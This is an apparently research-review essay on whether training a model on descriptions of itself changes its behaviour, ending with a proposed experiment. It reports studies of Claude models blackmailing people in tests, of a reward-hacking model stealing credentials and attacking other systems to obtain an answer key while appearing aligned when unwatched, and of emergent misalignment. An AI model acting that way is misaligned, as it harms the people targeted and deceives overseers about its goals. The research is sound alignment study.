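Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs. These results don't isolate the effect of teaching reasons. Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Later models did not have that training, but Anthropic changed many other things at the same time.

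Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They found that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents.

The researchers explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model then stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy and no high reward for misbehaving.

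## How can a self-description reach a model's actions, and do people have the same routes?

A self-description could affect what a model does by at least four routes. Three begin with training, and the fourth depends only on the words in the current conversation. People have rough equivalents of all four, but nobody can directly adjust a patient's brain until she describes herself in a particular way. Patients may also have reasons to keep a habit, and they can practise changing it outside therapy.

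| Route | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Training on words alters weights that also produce actions | Behaviour changes in much the same way whichever chatbot the words describe |
| Inferred character | The model learns what sort of character talks like this, and acts as that character | Related traits change too, though the text never mentioned them |
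| Recalled fact | The model learns a statement about itself and uses it later | Only the stated habit changes, and only when the model can tell that the statement is about it |
| Words in the conversation | A description in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning affects what comes next | Removing the words removes the effect, while the weights stay the same |

Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so the three training routes can overlap. To separate them, researchers have to vary what the text says and see which behaviours change.

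### Learning to explain can change actions

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, found that training a model only on its explanations of its actions can improve how it acts. A small Qwen model tried to fix software bugs, then explained which of its decisions had mattered, the evidence for this and when the lesson would apply again. The researchers trained the model to predict its explanation, but not the steps of the attempted fix. They left these explanations out of later prompts, so any benefit had to come through the weights.

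After this training, the model solved 49.2% of a standard set of 500 software problems, up from 44.2%, a gain of 25 problems. The content of the explanations also affected how the model worked. When the researchers asked it to explain how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer steps than those of a model trained on the usual explanations, even though the training never rewarded short attempts.

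However, many of these explanations are lessons about software, not about the model's habits. They also didn't need to describe the current model. In one comparison, the researchers used only attempts and explanations that the original model had produced before training, so the explanations became more outdated as the model changed. The trained model still solved 48.0% of the problems, keeping about three-quarters of the gain.

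The risk experiments showed that one simple internal change can affect both what a model says and what it does. Bozoukov and colleagues added a single fixed shift to their models' internal activity and reproduced the behaviour they had trained into them. Wang and colleagues found that models could also learn facts through similar shifts. A model trained only on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities could work out which city "City 12345" was, and a learned shift worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The same mechanism can therefore be involved in more than one of the routes.

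### What sort of character would say this?

Training may also affect actions by teaching a model what kind of character it is producing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to produce many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant, and makes the assistant more like a character who would give the reply in it.

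This would explain emergent misalignment, as when models trained to write insecure code become broadly harmful. It would also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names may state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The training texts don't mention harming people or the number of states, but someone who hides flaws in code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be from the nineteenth century.

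The strongest evidence comes from changing the context while keeping the behaviour the same. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write it without becoming broadly harmful. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

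The same account suggests a risk in teaching a chatbot a flattering self-description. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to say it doesn't know its instructions, when it does, will make it more willing to lie in general. A chatbot trained to say that it never gives in might also become less honest, if it has information that it sometimes does. This risk may be small, since models seem to know little about their ordinary habits.

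Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains. Finding a pattern of internal activity that looks like a character is not enough to confirm their account. *Social Priors* (2026) trained models on descriptions of AI users and found that such patterns changed along with the models' trust and cooperation but did not cause the changes in behaviour.

A model can also say what its developers want without becoming the character they hoped for. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find faults. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating, to see whether the documents would stop it from becoming harmful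 in other ways.

The documents did not reduce misalignment. After the coding training, misalignment scores (higher is worse) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them. But putting a similar message in the prompt during that training prevented most of the harm.

Documents did work when they taught the model a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote another set that associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and models that then learned to cheat gave more answers based on consequences. They suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the association between cheating and being bad. They tested only one model, and larger sets of documents might do more.

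### Using a remembered fact

A model may also learn a fact about itself in training and use it later, when the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In an early test, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then gave the model a question in English for Pangolin and checked whether it answered in German.

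Repeating the same descriptions word for word had little or no effect. Given 300 paraphrases of each description, the model acted on the descriptions 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for the original model. Recalling a description was easier than acting on it, especially for smaller models.

A model also has to recognize that the fact is about itself. Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a chatbot could learn that a certain model gives in to pushback but not use that knowledge in its own conversations because it doesn't realize it is that model.

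Facts about a habit can also make the habit easier to learn from examples. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) first trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about fictional chatbots. One chatbot, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers checked that none of the answers demonstrated this habit.

They then trained this model and an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on seven rounds of 50 example replies. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and by the last round more than 90% did. The examples never mentioned Axolotl or described the habit. In the fourth round, the model that had learned about Axolotl began to use more words starting with vowels than the ordinary copy did. By the end of that round, they made up half the words in its own replies. The ordinary copy took all seven rounds to reach that level.

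This suggests that a description can prepare a model to learn from practice. However, the study tested only one habit in this way, and found no significant effect in the smaller GPT-4o mini. The ordinary copy also skipped the first stage, which made replies shorter and might have helped in ways unrelated to Axolotl. A better comparison would have taught that copy about chatbots with other habits.

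It is also unclear whether the model applied the fact to itself. During the first two rounds, it became more likely to answer "Axolotl" when asked its name, but then it became less likely to, even as the habit grew stronger. It may have forgotten the name as training continued. Imran and colleagues also suggest that training may simply store the name and the description close together, so that examples of the habit activate both.

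Marks and colleagues see the Pangolin result as support for their own theory, because a fact about the assistant is also evidence about its character. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether other traits change. If a chatbot learned that it stands by correct answers and also became less willing to praise bad business plans, it would seem to have learned more than that one fact.

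### Does criticising an answer improve it?

The words in a conversation can affect a model's next step without any training. Its weights stay frozen while it talks to a user (*How LLMs Might Think*, 2026). *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gives an example from tasks that require an outside tool. One large Qwen model often judged correctly that it needed a tool but didn't use one. This was about 43 percentage points more common than the reverse, in which it misjudged the need but used a tool anyway. In a version that reasons in writing first, the difference was only 2 points. The two versions were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

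It is less certain that models can correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. More recent results vary by task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions and then revised their answers, in some tasks after writing a critique. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. On expert-level exam questions, scores rose by only 1 to 7 points, and the gain was statistically significant for two of the five models.

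Revision can also spoil good answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that it lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests with yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 with arithmetic problems and 9 of 26 with questions about cause and effect. The overall result depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

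Suppose a model revises its answers, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. If it starts with 60% right, revision raises accuracy by 13 points (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.05). If it starts with 90% right, accuracy falls by half a point, because it has nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

Zhang also found that instructions pushing models harder to switch answers did more harm than good on the reading questions. A request to reconsider may therefore work much like a user's objection. A chatbot that gives in too easily to users could also give in too easily to its own criticism, unless it can check the facts.

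Models in these studies reviewed one answer at a time. The results don't show whether a more general statement, such as "I tend to give in when users object", would help a model in its next conversation.

### How people differ

People's brains change as they learn, so practising a new description of oneself might affect behaviour directly. But a training algorithm can make a model more likely to produce a statement whether or not the model would otherwise accept it, while a therapist has to persuade the patient, who can disagree, change the subject or forget. A patient who avoids conflict might accept her therapist's description because she is afraid to contradict him.

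A person could also take on a new character by starting to think of herself as someone who speaks up, within limits set by her history and relationships. A programmer who learns to write careless code doesn't usually start wanting to harm people, but a fairly small amount of training can cause something like that change in a model.

Knowing a fact about oneself may help people learn from practice, as it seemed to help GPT-4o. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) describes the psychologist John Anderson's 1983 theory that people turn facts they can state into skills by practising. However, a developer chooses the examples on which a model practises, and the model can't avoid them. The woman has to decide to disagree with her husband, and her habit keeps her out of the arguments in which she would practise. If she speaks up, his reaction may teach her something that no therapist could, or frighten her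 into giving up.

The closest match may be between a model's written reasoning and a person's pause for thought. In the middle of an argument, the woman can remind herself that she tends to give in, and then say what she thinks. She can also remember the argument the next day, whereas a chatbot starts its next conversation without the reminder unless a developer saves it. A saved reminder, unlike a memory, doesn't fade.

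Researchers also have more control over models, since they can assign a training text at random but can't assign insight to patients. The text may not give a model self-knowledge, though, so they still have to check whether it has made the model's reports accurate.

### An experiment with true, false and generic descriptions

The designs used in therapy research suggest a better test. Suppose the caving chatbot gives in to 50% of objections about law and 10% of objections about geography. Researchers could train separate copies of it on one of three descriptions, each paraphrased many times:

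- True: it gives in to about half of objections about law and a tenth of those about geography.
- False: it gives in to about half of objections about geography and a tenth of those about law.
- Generic: AI chatbots often give in when users object.

The true and false descriptions are equally unflattering, so any difference between their effects should depend on which subject they name. Half of the copies in each group would also train on conversations in which a chatbot checks a disputed answer, keeps it if it is right and corrects it if it is wrong. The other half would train on equally long conversations without objections, making six versions in all. Every copy would have the same instruction to stand by correct answers, as a rough substitute for a patient's wish to change.

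The researchers would save each copy at ten points during training. They would ask each saved version how often it gives in on each subject and how often AI in general does. Then, in separate conversations, they would dispute 500 of its correct answers on each subject, along with some wrong answers to check that it still accepted valid corrections. Because they would test saved versions, the questions couldn't affect later training, whereas answering weekly questionnaires may change a patient.

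The measurements need to continue after training because, as Blandfort and Pawar found, a true description can become false when the training changes the behaviour. The four possible relations between self-knowledge and change make different predictions:

| Relation | True description compared with false | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge causes change | Reports become more accurate, then the copy gives in less on law | Helps most when combined with the true description |
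| Change causes self-knowledge | Only reports differ | The copy gives in less, then its reports become more accurate |
| A third factor causes both | Only reports differ | Reports and behaviour both change, in no fixed order |
| Neither affects the other, and no third factor links them | Only reports differ | Only behaviour changes |

Copies might also change their behaviour through suggestion rather than insight, by simply acting out whatever description they learn. Those trained on the false description would then give in less on law and more on geography, while those trained on the true one would carry on as before.

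If practice changed both a model's reports and its behaviour, the order of the changes might not be clear enough to show why. A model can't tell that it has improved unless it sees its own replies, so the researchers could ask for each report twice, once without examples and once after showing the model a sample of its recent conversations. If the reports became accurate only with the sample, the model would be learning about itself from its changed behaviour. If they became accurate without it, practice had probably altered something inside the model that affects both reports and behaviour.

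A few more tests would help identify the route. If the copies also began to flatter users more or less than before, they might have learned a new character. If the effect disappeared when the prompt gave the chatbot another name, a remembered fact would be the more likely route. The researchers could also put each description in the original chatbot's prompt, to see what effect it has without training. They should repeat the training at least five times for each version, because models trained in the same way can turn out quite differently.

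Part of this experiment would work with patients. It would be wrong to give the woman a false account of her marriage, but researchers could randomly give each patient either a summary of their own diary or a description of what people with similar difficulties usually do. Half of each group would then practise if-then plans. Unlike the chatbots, the patients would decide for themselves whether to believe what they read and whether to practise.
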